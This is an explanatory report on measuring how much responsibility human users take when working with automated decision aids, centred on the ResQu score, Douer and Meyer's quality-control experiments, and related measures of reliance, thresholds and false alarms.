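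*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to the probability of a bad outcome. In its example, two vehicles approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they collide. If both had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so they would still have collided with probability 0.12. The method divides only the remaining 0.88 between them. The first vehicle gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first was more likely to stop if it braked. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin criticise Shapley methods for blaming whoever contributes most to a task. That criticism applies less here, because there is no blame to divide among agents who did everything possible to prevent the outcome.

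The simplest measure is the gain in payoff from including the user, which is 7 points for the weak inspector. The table gives every result for this inspector at the original threshold.

| Measure | Question | Weak inspector, strong aid |
|---|---|---|
| ResQu score | How much of the variation in the user's actions does the aid's output leave unexplained? | 12% |
| Degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1) | How close was this act to being decisive? | 1 for every item |
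| Blameworthiness | How much could the person have expected to reduce the harm, and at what cost? | About 0.02 for the green-lit item above |
| Shapley value | How should the participants divide the joint gain? | 26% |
| Gain in payoff | What would the factory lose without the user? | 7 points, under 1% of the joint gain |

### More than two answers

The general ResQu formula works for any number of categories, but scores from tasks with different numbers of categories are not comparable. If a user follows an aid nine times in ten and otherwise picks evenly among the remaining options, the score is 47 per cent with two equally common categories and 25 per cent with eight. More categories also require more data, because a table of eight outputs by eight actions has 64 cells to estimate, compared with four cells for two categories.

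The score also depends on what counts as an action. For example, an aid might recommend drug treatment for half of all patients, and a doctor might always follow it but choose the dose, using each of four doses equally often. The doctor scores 0 if the action is only whether to treat, but 50 per cent if it includes the dose.

When the aid writes its recommendations as free text, hardly any output occurs twice, so an analyst cannot fill in the table. If the user still chooses among a few actions, the analyst can sort each recommendation by the action it recommends and calculate the score as before. This doesn't work when the product is itself a text, so researchers then take the probabilities from a language model, which assigns a probability to each successive word or word fragment.

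Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, measure how surprising a finished text is to a language model, first without the person's prompt and then with it. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the text's probability. If the prompt reduces it from 100 units to 40, the human contribution is 60 per cent of the text's information. The ResQu score instead measures the part of the user's action that the aid's output does not explain.

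Xie and colleagues took 2,000 items from each of four fields (news, poems, and the abstracts of papers and patents) and had six language models write new versions. The models started from the full text, a summary, a title or, except for poems, only a subject. The scores generally fell in that order. Human annotators compared 1,500 pairs of outputs and agreed with the score's ranking in 96 per cent of them. That figure overstates the agreement, because Xie and colleagues included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

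In these tests the prompts that supplied more information also supplied more substance. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, separated the two by adding eight random codes to a prompt that otherwise contained only a title, and asking the model to copy them into its article. For one model the average score rose from 0.55 to 0.75, although the codes meant nothing. Articles by another model averaged 0.85 when the evaluator saw the whole prompt and 0.15 when it saw the prompt without the codes. The codes earn a lot of credit because they are nearly impossible to guess without the prompt and nearly certain with it. The bank employee's override was important but earned almost no credit, for the same reason: entropy measures how unexpected something is, not how important it is. The codes are conspicuous, and subtler tricks with word choice had little or no effect in pilot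 tests.

They also prove a limit for any method that uses only the prompt and the text. If a person could have either written the prompt or pasted it from another model, the method must be wrong in one of the two cases by at least half of the disputed contribution. The same argument applies to the factory, where an inspector who examined every item and agreed with the lamp leaves the same log as one who copied it, so no formula that uses only the log can distinguish them.

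Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, come closer to measuring what the person adds. They compare a document with one that a model writes from the task description alone. Their program extracts the facts from both, has the model rebuild each text from its facts, and removes facts from the document until its rebuilt version is no more surprising than the model's own. The score is the fraction of facts removed. For 100 news articles, with the headline as the task, the median was 0.7 for articles by people and 0.0 for articles by the same model. Translating the human articles into German or Korean and back barely changed the results. But text from a different model still received some credit, and an invented fact could presumably raise the score as much as a true one.

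### Advice in conversation

In a conversation, the user can influence the decision by changing the aid's advice. Suppose a language model working from patients' files recommends the right treatment for 70 patients in 100. A doctor tells it what she found when she examined the patients, and its revised advice is right for 85. If she always follows the revised advice, her ResQu score is 0, even though 15 more patients get the right treatment because of her. She would have scored higher if she had withheld her findings and overruled the model. An analyst should therefore save the advice the model gives before the user's input and use it as the baseline.

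*MindCopilot* (2026) describes measures of how people write with a language model, based on which suggestions they accept and how much they edit afterwards. In a user study and expert annotation, these measures matched people's judgements better than measures of the finished text alone. They are good evidence of effort and friction, but they can miss where an idea came from, because a user who accepts a suggestion unchanged may have supplied the idea behind it two messages earlier.

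### What to report beside the score

An organisation should report the payoff with and without the user. In the first rectangle experiment, the weak participants did worse with the strong aid than the aid would have done alone. At a neutral threshold, their payoff with the aid would be about 620 points per 1,000 items, compared with about 700 for the aid alone. Calculating these figures requires knowing the true condition of rejected items as well as accepted ones, so a real factory would have to open a sample of its rejects.

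It should also report how often overrides are right, separately for alarms and all-clears. With the factory's payoffs, accepting a red-lit item raises the expected score only if the inspector is right more than 60 per cent of the time, while for rejecting a green-lit item the threshold is 40 per cent. The ideal weak inspector is right in 69 per cent of red-light overrides and about half of green-light overrides. A manager who saw only the green-light figure might forbid those overrides, even though they add as many points as the red-light ones.

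Rare, serious cases need a separate test. If one occurs in every 2,000 decisions on average, a log of 1,000 decisions has a 61 per cent chance of containing none, and it takes about 6,000 decisions to be 95 per cent sure of seeing one. It is quicker to add known examples to the user's normal work and count how many the user catches. The report should give the count and not just a percentage, because a user who catches nine out of ten could have a true catch rate as low as 56 per cent. There must also be few examples, because users who see such cases more often than usual may start to look for them.

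## Measuring the share users take and the share they perceive

Measuring the share users take requires a log of their decisions, and measuring the share they perceive requires a questionnaire.

### From a log to a score

Each log entry needs the aid's output as the user saw it, the user's final action, the user's identity, the time, and the aid's version and threshold. If someone later establishes the item's true condition, the log should include that too. An analyst can calculate the ResQu score without the true condition, but needs it to calculate the user's thresholds or the payoff.

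Users should also judge some cases without the aid, because the theoretical share depends on their own sensitivity. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, gave 80 students 60 practice items and 60 test items before introducing an aid. The students then practiced with the aid on another 80 items before the main test. Workplaces have no such schedule, so the analyst has to plot how often users overrule the aid in successive batches of cases and discard the batches before the rate levels off.

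Suppose that 1,000 items remain in the log of a weak inspector using the strong aid.

| | Inspector rejects | Inspector accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 379 | 46 | 425 |
| Green light | 50 | 525 | 575 |
| Total | 429 | 571 | 1,000 |

The inspector's action has an entropy of 0.985 bits, and 0.455 bits remain once the colour is known. The score is 0.455 / 0.985, or 46 per cent.

The inspector's thresholds show where this share comes from. Wiczorek and Meyer calculate the cutoff separately after each colour:

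cutoff = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Suppose later checks show that the inspector rejected 327 of the 350 defective items with a red light and 52 of the 75 intact ones. These rates are 93 and 69 per cent, with z-scores of about 1.5 and 0.5, and the cutoff after red is −1. If the inspector also rejected 15 of the 50 defective items with a green light and 35 of the 525 intact ones, the cutoff after green is +1. Wiczorek and Meyer measure compliance by how far an alarm lowers the cutoff from its unaided position, and reliance by how far an all-clear raises it. This inspector's unaided cutoff is 0, so compliance and reliance both equal 1, compared with an ideal of 1.95.

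A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z-score. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes a common fix, which replaces 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases used to calculate the rate.

### Sample size, bias and drift

With 50 items, the score for an inspector like this one has a margin of error of about ±27 percentage points at the 95 per cent level. The margin falls to ±10 with about 350 items and to ±6 with 1,000. Small logs are even less informative about users who rarely overrule the aid. The ideal weak inspector overrules it on about 16 items in 1,000, so a log of 50 items has a 46 per cent chance of containing no overrides, which gives a score of 0.

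It takes more data to estimate the cutoffs than the score. Fifty items include, on average, only two or three defective ones that get a green light, and half of the estimated cutoff after a green light depends on them.

Small samples also make the score too low on average, because chance coincidences between colour and action look like real dependence. A standard remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (k − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits to each entropy, where k is the number of non-empty cells and N is the number of cases. With 50 cases in a two-by-two table, it raises a score of 46 per cent by about two points. The bias grows with the size of the table. With eight equally common outputs and eight equally common actions, a user who ignored the aid would score about 94 per cent instead of 100 per cent after 200 cases.

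Combining different periods usually has the opposite effect and raises the score. Suppose the lamp is red half the time, and an inspector follows it four times in five during the first month and every time during the second. The monthly scores are 72 and 0 per cent, which average 36, but a single table for both months gives 47 per cent. Combining users can distort the score even more. An inspector who always copies the lamp and one who always does the opposite both score 0, but their combined table can score 100 per cent. The analyst should therefore calculate a score for each user in each period and then average the scores.

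A new measurement period should begin whenever the aid changes, even if users don't seem to notice. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, the aid's reliability affected performance less when trials of different reliability were randomly mixed than when each level had its own block. Since a usable score takes hundreds of cases, the override rates after red and after green warn of drift sooner.

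### The questionnaire

Douer and Meyer asked participants to rate six statements from 1 to 7 after using each aid. Q1 concerned the aid's ability to tell intact items from faulty ones, and Q2 the participant's own ability to do so. Three statements concerned contribution: whether participants had used the aid's indications (Q3), had relied on these more than on their own detection (Q4), and could have done about as well without the aid (Q5). Douer and Meyer reversed the scores for Q3 and Q4, then averaged the three scores to measure subjective responsibility. The answers were consistent enough to justify averaging, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.82 in the second.

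The last statement (Q6), that a human aided by this system "remains responsible for the classification process", is the only one that mentions responsibility. Q3 to Q5 are about contribution, so an organisation that wants to know about blame or duty has to ask separately. It would also help to ask users how many of the last 100 recommendations they overruled, since the organisation can check their answers against the log.

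### Two experiments with rectangles

For the first experiment, Douer and Meyer recruited 60 students at Tel Aviv University, most of them engineers. They set each student's sensitivity by varying how much the lengths of intact and defective rectangles overlapped, so that half the students had a d′ of 1 and the other half had a d′ of 2.3. Every student worked with both a weak aid (d′ of 1) and a strong one (d′ of 2.3), for 100 items each, and half started with the weak aid. Each rectangle appeared in a different place on the screen so that nobody could mark a cutoff with a finger. After every decision, the student learned whether it was correct and how many points it had earned. Students received 40 shekels (about 12 dollars), and those with more points had a better chance of winning another 100.

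The second experiment had 30 new students, all with a d′ of 1. They used two strong aids, one with the matching threshold of 1 and one with a threshold of 0.03.

| User and aid | Theoretical share | Measured share | Joint d′: best possible / achieved | Own contribution (Q3–Q5) | Another person's responsibility (Q6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak user, weak aid | 69% | 77% | 1.3 / 1.1 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
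| Weak user, strong aid | 12% | 46% | 2.3 / 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Strong user, weak aid | 87% | 85% | 2.3 / 2.1 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Strong user, strong aid | 47% | 60% | 3.0 / 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Second experiment: weak user, strong aid, threshold 1 | 12% | 43% | 2.3 / 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Second experiment: weak user, strong aid, threshold 0.03 | 73% | 85% | 1.4 / 1.0 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

As the model predicts, the measured share fell when the aid was better and rose when the user was better. In the second experiment, weak users took a share of 85 per cent with the low-threshold aid and 43 per cent with the well-matched one, which supports the model's less obvious prediction about mismatched thresholds.

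Across the six group averages, the correlation between theoretical and measured share is 0.98. Douer and Meyer take this as evidence that the model describes behaviour as well as prescribing it. But a correlation shows only how closely the points follow some straight line, and the line here is roughly

measured share = 37 + 0.58 × theoretical share

The participants' shares therefore changed by little more than half as much as they should have. The line is close to the optimum for high shares and far above it for low ones, which is why the correlation can be 0.98 despite a gap of 34 points. For a similar task, the line would predict an average user's share better than the theoretical share would, but it can't be trusted below 12 per cent, where there are no data.

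Individuals are harder to forecast than groups. The spread of scores in the second experiment implies that individuals using the aid with a threshold of 1 typically differed from their group's 43 per cent by about 20 points. Chance in a log of 50 items would account for about 14 of those points.

### What the gap cost

With that aid, participants' average cutoffs were −1 after red and +1 after green, the same as in the 1,000-item log above. An inspector with these cutoffs overrules the lamp on 96 items, correcting 38 of its errors and reversing 58 of its correct signals. With the usual payoffs, the inspector earns 652 points, or about 0.65 per item. Ideal use would earn 0.71 per item, and copying the lamp without looking at the items would earn 0.70. By taking too large a share, the inspector therefore earns about 55 fewer points per 1,000 items than with ideal use, and 48 fewer than by copying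 the lamp.

Participants probably lost more than that. Those cutoffs should produce a joint d′ of about 2.1, but participants' joint d′ was 2.0, which would earn about 620 points at a neutral threshold. Inconsistent cutoffs or errors in judging length by eye could explain the difference. Douer and Meyer set sensitivity through the lengths of the rectangles and did not test participants without an aid, so the participants' real d′ may have been below 1. If so, the optimal share was less than 12 per cent and the gap was larger than it appears.

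The size of the gap between the measured and theoretical shares is a poor guide to how much performance users lose. With the low-threshold aid, the measured share was only 12 points above the theoretical one. A green light from that aid was right 99 per cent of the time, so participants should have rejected a green-lit item only if its length was more than 4.6 standard deviations above the midpoint, which almost never happens. Instead, they rejected items more than 0.6 standard deviations above it. That mistake alone would lose them about 55 points per 1,000 items, and a smaller error after red lights brings the total loss to over 70. Strong users with the weak aid took almost exactly the right share, 85 per cent against 87, but achieved a joint d′ of 2.1 when 2.3 was possible.

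### Why users underused the better aid

Douer and Meyer conclude that weak participants overestimated their own ability. The cutoffs of −1 and +1 fit that explanation, because they would be ideal for someone with a d′ of about 1.9. But they would also be ideal for someone with a d′ of 1 whose lamp was right 73 per cent of the time instead of 87, so the cutoffs alone cannot show whether participants were overconfident or distrusted the lamp.

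The ratings are also inconclusive. In the second experiment, participants rated the well-matched aid's ability 5.9 out of 7 and their own 4.1, so they knew the aid was better. But they may not have realised how much better, or what that implied for any single item.

Wiczorek and Meyer tested the overconfidence explanation more directly. Their students sorted bars by length in a similar quality-control task and had an unaided d′ of 1.8. Half used an aid with a d′ of 2.6. These students reached a joint d′ of only 2.0 without feedback during the test and 2.5 with it, still slightly below the aid alone. Confidence after the unaided test did not predict how much students later used the aid. Trust after training predicted it weakly, with a correlation of 0.31 between trust and reliance on green lights.

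Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people treat the aid as a team-mate. If the task is theirs and the aid is there to help, they feel they ought to contribute, whether or not this improves the result. Wiczorek and Meyer did not test this, but it fits participants who rate an aid above themselves and still overrule it. The instructions in Douer and Meyer's experiments may have had a similar effect. Douer and Meyer told participants that the factory was considering two systems and that their mission was to rate and compare them, which gave participants a reason to keep checking the lamp against their own eyes.

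Both studies had students from one university do simulated quality control, and Meyer worked on both. The second rectangle experiment closely replicated the 12 per cent case with new participants, but no other research group appears to have repeated the measurement of responsibility. The broader finding, that people with a good aid often do worse than the aid alone, has much wider support. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same face. A simulated recognition system made them more accurate, but on average they remained less accurate than the system, even if they said they trusted it.

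Professionals may behave differently from students. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an aid improved novices' detection but had no clear effect on that of certified screeners. The difference between the groups' gains narrowly missed statistical significance. Even if the difference is real, it may only mean that the aid could do little to improve the detection of people who were already good at it, as the model would predict.

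### What shaped the ratings

Participants appear to have noticed when they were contributing more, since their ratings of their own contribution had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares across the six group averages. Douer and Meyer then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, to find out what participants based their ratings on.

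In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, the share that participants actually took mediated 32 per cent of the effect of the experimental conditions on how they rated their contribution. When participants' views of the aid's ability and of their own were added, the three variables together mediated 71 per cent. The aid's perceived ability accounted for half of this mediated effect, and the measured share for a little over a quarter. In the second experiment, the three variables mediated 94 per cent of the effect, and the aid's perceived ability accounted for about three quarters of that. So people's sense of their contribution depended more on how good the aid seemed than on how much they had influenced the decisions.

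This finding is less secure than it looks from the numbers. Participants rated the aid and their own contribution in the same questionnaire, and two of the three contribution questions asked how much they had used the aid, so some of the link between the ratings may come from the wording. The measured share came from only 50 decisions per person, so it contains a lot of chance variation, which weakens its apparent influence. Douer and Meyer also varied the aids, not people's opinions of them. A direct test would change what participants believe about an aid while keeping its signals the same.

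Douer and Meyer also report that participants judged another person's responsibility much as they judged their own. However, they compared normalised averages, which removes any difference in level. In the original ratings, participants rated the other person's responsibility 1.0 to 1.8 points higher than their own in every condition. The normalised values were identical in the second experiment, but it had only two conditions, and any two pairs of averages in the same order become identical when normalised to the same mean and spread.

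The raw difference also doesn't show that people hold others to a higher standard, because Q6 is about whether a human remains responsible, while the questions about oneself are about who contributed what. To compare the two, researchers would have to ask the same question about a person who acts and a person who watches.

### Other measures of reliance

Most research on whether people use an aid properly measures reliance, not responsibility. In this research, "reliance" usually means following any advice, not just an all-clear. The simplest measure is how often the user agrees with the aid, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement includes cases where the user would have made the same choice without the aid.

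*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and finds three approaches to measuring reliance. Ten studies used the "traditional" view, in which users over-rely when they follow wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Another ten used the "appropriateness" view, which considers only cases where the user's first answer differs from the advice. In this view, relative AI reliance is the fraction of wrong first answers that users change when the advice is right, and relative self-reliance is the fraction of correct first answers that they keep when the advice is wrong. The remaining two used the "dominance" view, which sorts the combinations of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the aid's influence was helpful or harmful.

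(The review's appendix misprints two formulas. It gives relative self-reliance the same numerator and denominator, and it turns the weight of advice upside down. That measure, for numerical estimates, is the distance the user moved divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice.)

The table applies several of these measures to three weak inspectors using the strong aid. It assumes each inspector would first judge the item alone, using the threshold that works best without the aid.

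| Measure | Ideal use | Cutoffs of −1 and +1 | Copies the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResQu score | 12% | 46% | 0% |
| Agreement with the lamp | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Lamp followed when first judgement differed | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Relative AI reliance | 98% | 78% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 11% | 45% | 0% |
| Wrong signals followed | 93% | 69% | 100% |
| Points per 1,000 items | 707 | 652 | 700 |

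The ideal inspector follows 93 per cent of the lamp's wrong signals. Under the traditional view this would be severe over-reliance, but no other policy earns more from the same information. Relative self-reliance has the same problem, as it is four times as high for the inspector who earns less. These measures are based on what later turned out to be true, while the inspector can only go by what is probable. A perfect score on every measure would require an inspector who never erred when the lamp was wrong.

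In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare users with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They define reliance as the probability of following the aid when the user's own judgement differs. They then divide the user's lost payoff into reliance loss, which comes from following the aid too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two losses, they calculate the best payoff anyone could get while following the aid exactly as often as the user did.

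For the inspector with cutoffs of −1 and +1, nearly all of the 55 lost points are reliance loss. The further 30 or so that real participants lost would mostly be discrimination loss. Separating the two is more useful to a manager than the ResQu gap because they have different remedies. Reducing reliance loss requires a larger shift in the user's thresholds, while reducing discrimination loss requires better or more consistent judgement of individual items. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gain an ideal user could make over the person or the aid alone, whichever is better. Here that gain is only 7 points, so the reliance loss is nearly eight times as large, and raw points are easier to interpret.

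Their method requires the true answers and the judgement each user made before seeing the advice. Twenty of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected such a first answer. Collecting first answers in a workplace takes extra time, and it may change behaviour by making people examine cases they would otherwise have accepted without checking. The ResQu score requires only the ordinary log, so it is useful for finding users or periods worth a closer look. A sample with first answers and true answers can then show what is wrong.

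### When users take too little

Users can follow an aid's mistakes without taking too little responsibility, because even ideal users follow many of them. In the face-matching study, people who trusted the system accepted more of its errors, but they also gained more from using it. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants raised more false alarms when the software gave an incorrect cue than when it gave none. The extra false alarms are harmful, but even an ideal reader gives some weight to a cue that is usually right.

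The other half of Wiczorek and Meyer's students also had an unaided d′ of 1.8, but their aid had a d′ of only 1.05, and their joint d′ fell to 1.6. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that these students should have ignored the aid, but if its errors were independent of the students', ideal use would have raised their d′ to about 2.0. This would have required shifting the cutoff by about 0.47 after each colour. The students who received feedback came close, with shifts of 0.6 after red and 0.5 after green. They seem to have given the aid about the right weight but judged the bars less well than before, perhaps because they looked less carefully or grew tired over 200 items. If so, an analyst who saw only the ResQu score would have missed the decline in the students' own judgement.

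Guo and colleagues used a rational benchmark to reanalyse an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than was optimal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss relative to the benchmark came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

None of these experiments resembles the conditions in which the Royal Majesty ran aground. In Douer and Meyer's task, 40 per cent of items were defective, participants had nothing else to do, and they lost points immediately for every mistake. These conditions encourage people to look for themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer note that research on complacency has mostly used monitoring tasks with highly reliable automation, where a user may watch for hours without finding anything to correct. A night-shift operator with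 such a system may not take too large a share, as participants in these experiments did.

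## Comparing aids by accuracy, threshold and user share

Before buying an aid, a factory can compare the candidates in a spreadsheet. It calculates the payoff and the user's share for each option, including no aid, assuming an ideal user. Then it substitutes a more realistic user, varies the inputs it is unsure about and checks whether the same option still has the highest payoff. The factory should base its choice on the payoff and use the share for planning, because the share predicts how much of the deciding the inspector will do.

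### Four designs for one inspector

Suppose the weak inspector, with a d′ of 1, could work without an aid, with a weak aid, or with a strong aid at either of two thresholds. The defect rate and payoffs are the same as before. Douer and Meyer published the shares for the three aids but no payoffs, so the payoffs below are calculated from their formulas and settings.

For example, the strong aid with a threshold of 0.03 turns its lamp red for 99.6 per cent of defective items and 65 per cent of intact ones. A red light lowers the ideal inspector's cutoff only to −0.43, while a green light raises it to about 4.6. The inspector then rejects 329 of 400 defective items and 183 of 600 intact ones. The 746 correct decisions earn 746 points, the 183 false alarms lose 183 and the 71 misses lose 142, which leaves about 420 points per 1,000 items, or 0.42 per item.

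| Design | Optimal share | Ideal user | Lamp alone | Participants, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 100% | 0.26 | – | – |
| Weak aid (d′ 1, threshold 1) | 69% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Strong aid, mismatched threshold (d′ 2.3, threshold 0.03) | 73% | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Strong aid, matched threshold (d′ 2.3, threshold 1) | 12% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The user's share is smallest with the best design and rises to 100% with the worst. A factory that wanted to maximize its inspector's influence would therefore use no aid. If it had to choose between the strong aid with the right threshold and the same aid with the wrong one, it would choose the wrong threshold and lose almost 290 points per 1,000 items.

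A small share isn't a good target either. If training raised the inspector's d′ from 1 to 2.3, the optimal share with the matched aid would rise from 12 to 47 per cent and the payoff from 0.71 to 0.84. When the user's share rises, the designer needs to know whether the user has improved or the aid has become less useful.

### Replacing the ideal user

The last column of the table uses the joint d′ that Douer and Meyer's participants achieved with each aid. It assumes a neutral threshold overall, which gives the highest payoff possible at that d′, so participants may have done worse. The matched aid still comes first by a wide margin. The mismatched strong aid would give an ideal user slightly more than the weak one, but it apparently gave the participants slightly less. These two results come from separate experiments, and the difference rests on a joint d′ of 1.0 against 1.1, so it is safer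 to treat the two aids as equal.

The mismatched aid also looks no better than no aid, since an ideal unaided inspector earns 0.26 too. Real unaided inspectors might earn less, so a factory considering a doubtful aid should test some of them before signing a contract.

According to Wiczorek and Meyer, most studies find people underuse alarm systems, as these participants did. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a recent study of compliance with an automated aid, participants followed correct advice on about 75 per cent of trials. Among those who sometimes followed it and sometimes refused, the average miss distance was 32.9 when they followed it and 68.9 when they refused. Participants chose when to refuse and may have done so more often on hard trials, so the gap probably overstates how much refusing increased the miss distance.

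Some users have the opposite bias. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which describes a scale for measuring people's tendency to become complacent, operators are more likely to monitor too little when a system is highly reliable. In one experiment it cites, people caught more of an aid's failures when the aid was less reliable, but still fewer than people working manually.

A completely complacent user copies the lamp and earns the payoff in the "lamp alone" column. A designer who can't tell which bias to expect can treat the last two columns as a rough range. For the matched strong aid, the range is 0.62 to 0.70, and even 0.62 is well above what an ideal user could earn with any other design. For the mismatched aid, the range is 0.22 to 0.26, far below the ideal user's 0.42, so someone who bought it based on the ideal figure would probably be disappointed.

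### Varying the inputs

The matched aid remains the best of the three even with large errors in the inputs. If the inspector's d′ is 0.5, an ideal user earns 0.70 with the matched aid and 0.27 with each of the other two. If d′ is 1.5, the user earns 0.74 with the matched aid, 0.57 with the mismatched one and 0.53 with the weak one.

A more informative test is how far an input would have to move before the choice changed. If the vendor has exaggerated the strong aid's sensitivity, its true d′ could be as low as about 1.16 with a threshold of 1 before its payoff was no higher than that of an aid with a d′ of 2.3 and a threshold of 0.03. For this inspector, the wrong threshold therefore wastes about half of the aid's sensitivity.

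The penalty for a miss would also have to be much higher. The threshold of 1 scores much better at 2 points per miss and still scores better at 10. The two settings score the same only when the penalty reaches about 20 points, ten times the original figure. A factory that makes brake parts has to consider that possibility, while one whose customers merely return defective items can ignore it.

The defect rate changes the value of the inspector as well as that of the aid. If defects fall to 10 per cent and nobody adjusts the lamp, the pair with a threshold of 1 earns 0.81 and the lamp alone earns 0.74. If an engineer resets the threshold to suit the new rate, the lamp alone earns about 0.85. The inspector therefore added value mostly by compensating for a threshold that an engineer could quickly have reset.

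### Why a better aid can deserve less reliance

At a threshold of 1, a red or green light from the strong aid provides 1.95 units of evidence. At a threshold of 0.03, a green light provides about 4.55 units and a red light only 0.43, and the light is red for 79 per cent of items. For those items, the inspector has little evidence beyond what they can see themselves, which is why the optimal user share is 73 per cent.

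Douer and Meyer explain the effect by saying that an aid's recommendations may conflict with what the user wants, so the user relies on them less. This explanation is right on average, but with the low-threshold lamp it applies only to the red lights, since an ideal user still follows every green one.

The calculated effect of a difference in thresholds on the user's share of responsibility depends on how sensitive the user and the aid are. A user three times as sensitive as the aid has a very high share whatever the thresholds. When the aid is three times as sensitive as the user, the user's share is under 10 per cent if their thresholds are similar, but between 40 and 50 per cent if one threshold is more than ten times the other. The effect is stronger still when the aid is only one and a half times as sensitive as the user and neither is very sensitive, because the aid is then not sensitive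 enough to make up for a badly placed threshold.

Designers choose low thresholds mainly because they fear misses. If a patient dies after a monitor fails to sound an alarm, the family's lawyer will look at the company that made the monitor. False alarms take up nurses' time, a few seconds each, and rarely affect the manufacturer. A mismatch can also arise without this motive. Douer and Meyer note that designers and users may have different estimates of how common the event is, as when a vendor tunes a product on data from a hospital with sicker patients.

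In the factory, this kind of caution lets more defective items through: a lower threshold reduces the lamp's own misses but increases those of the lamp and inspector together. Of 400 defective items, the lamp gives a green light to about 50 at a threshold of 1 and to only one or two at 0.03. But the inspector makes the final choice, and an ideal inspector lets 49 through when the threshold is 1 and 71 when it is 0.03. With the average cutoffs that Douer and Meyer's participants used, the figures would be 58 and 110.

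The low threshold also changes who appears to be at fault for the misses. With the matched lamp, 46 of the 49 defects that the ideal inspector missed had a green light. With the low-threshold lamp, 70 of the 71 missed defects had a red light that the inspector overruled. Anyone reading the log would conclude that the aid had caught nearly everything and the inspector had ignored it, although the inspector made the best possible use of a signal that was wrong half the time. Such a log may help a manufacturer worried about lawsuits, but a buyer should ask how many defects the aid and user together are expected to miss.

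A low threshold makes sense if misses really are that serious and the user's instructions reflect it. With a penalty of 20 points per miss, an ideal inspector would let through about 2 defective items with the low-threshold lamp and 15 with the other. A low threshold also makes sense when a second check is cheap and much more accurate than the alarm, as when a blood test follows a screening questionnaire. Unlike a weak inspector, a user with such a check can dismiss most of the false alarms without missing many real cases.

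### False alarms and misses

With the factory's payoffs, the direction of a mismatch makes no difference in the model. A threshold of 33, at which the lamp misses most defects but almost never gives a false alarm, yields 0.42 per item for an ideal user, the same as a threshold of 0.03. Real users seem to tolerate one kind of error less than the other.

The usual prediction is that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a deliberately awkward gauge that went out of range in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no aid, and another had a spoken alert that was always right. The other two groups had alerts that were right on 48 of 80 trials. One alert caught all 40 failures but also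 sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials, and the other never gave a false alarm but caught only 8 failures. Dixon and colleagues told participants which kind of error to expect.

Students without an aid detected failures with a d′ of 3.0. Students using the miss-prone alert had a d′ of 2.6, which was not reliably lower, and those using the false-alarm-prone alert had a d′ of 2.0, which was reliably lower. Both alerts were much less sensitive than the students, with a d′ of about 1.4 by the usual formula. An ideal user would still have done slightly better with either alert than without one.

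Compliance stayed high in the miss-prone group, who responded to every true alert. They relied less on silence, correctly leaving the gauge alone on 82 per cent of the silent normal trials, compared with 93 per cent in the perfect-alert group. Students in the false-alarm group accepted only 35 per cent of the false alerts. They also tracked the ball worse than the perfect-alert group while their alert was silent, although its silence was always correct and they had no need to watch the gauge then. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance, while misses damage only reliance. Earlier drone simulations that they cite had similar results. In one, eye tracking showed that frequent false alarms drew people's attention to the raw data.

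Frequent alerts could also explain the loss of reliance. The false-alarm-prone alert sounded on 72 of 80 trials, always within the first 12 seconds, so a student who expected to have to check a difficult gauge at any moment had good reason to start reading it early. Each group had only eight students, and the analysis left out one student from the miss-prone group. The difference in tracking between the two imperfect alerts was not statistically significant.

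Participants distrusted green lights in Douer and Meyer's second experiment, where the low-threshold aid was also prone to false alarms. This is further evidence for the conclusion, but participants saw only about 11 green lights in 50 trials, which gave them few chances to learn how reliable green was.

Evidence from driving is mixed. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite repeated findings that false alarms make people respond less. They also cite simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without, even though more than 20 per cent of the warnings were false. The results may differ because a driver can respond to an alarm in a second, by glancing at the road and lifting a foot, whereas the students had to do mental arithmetic while steering a ball.

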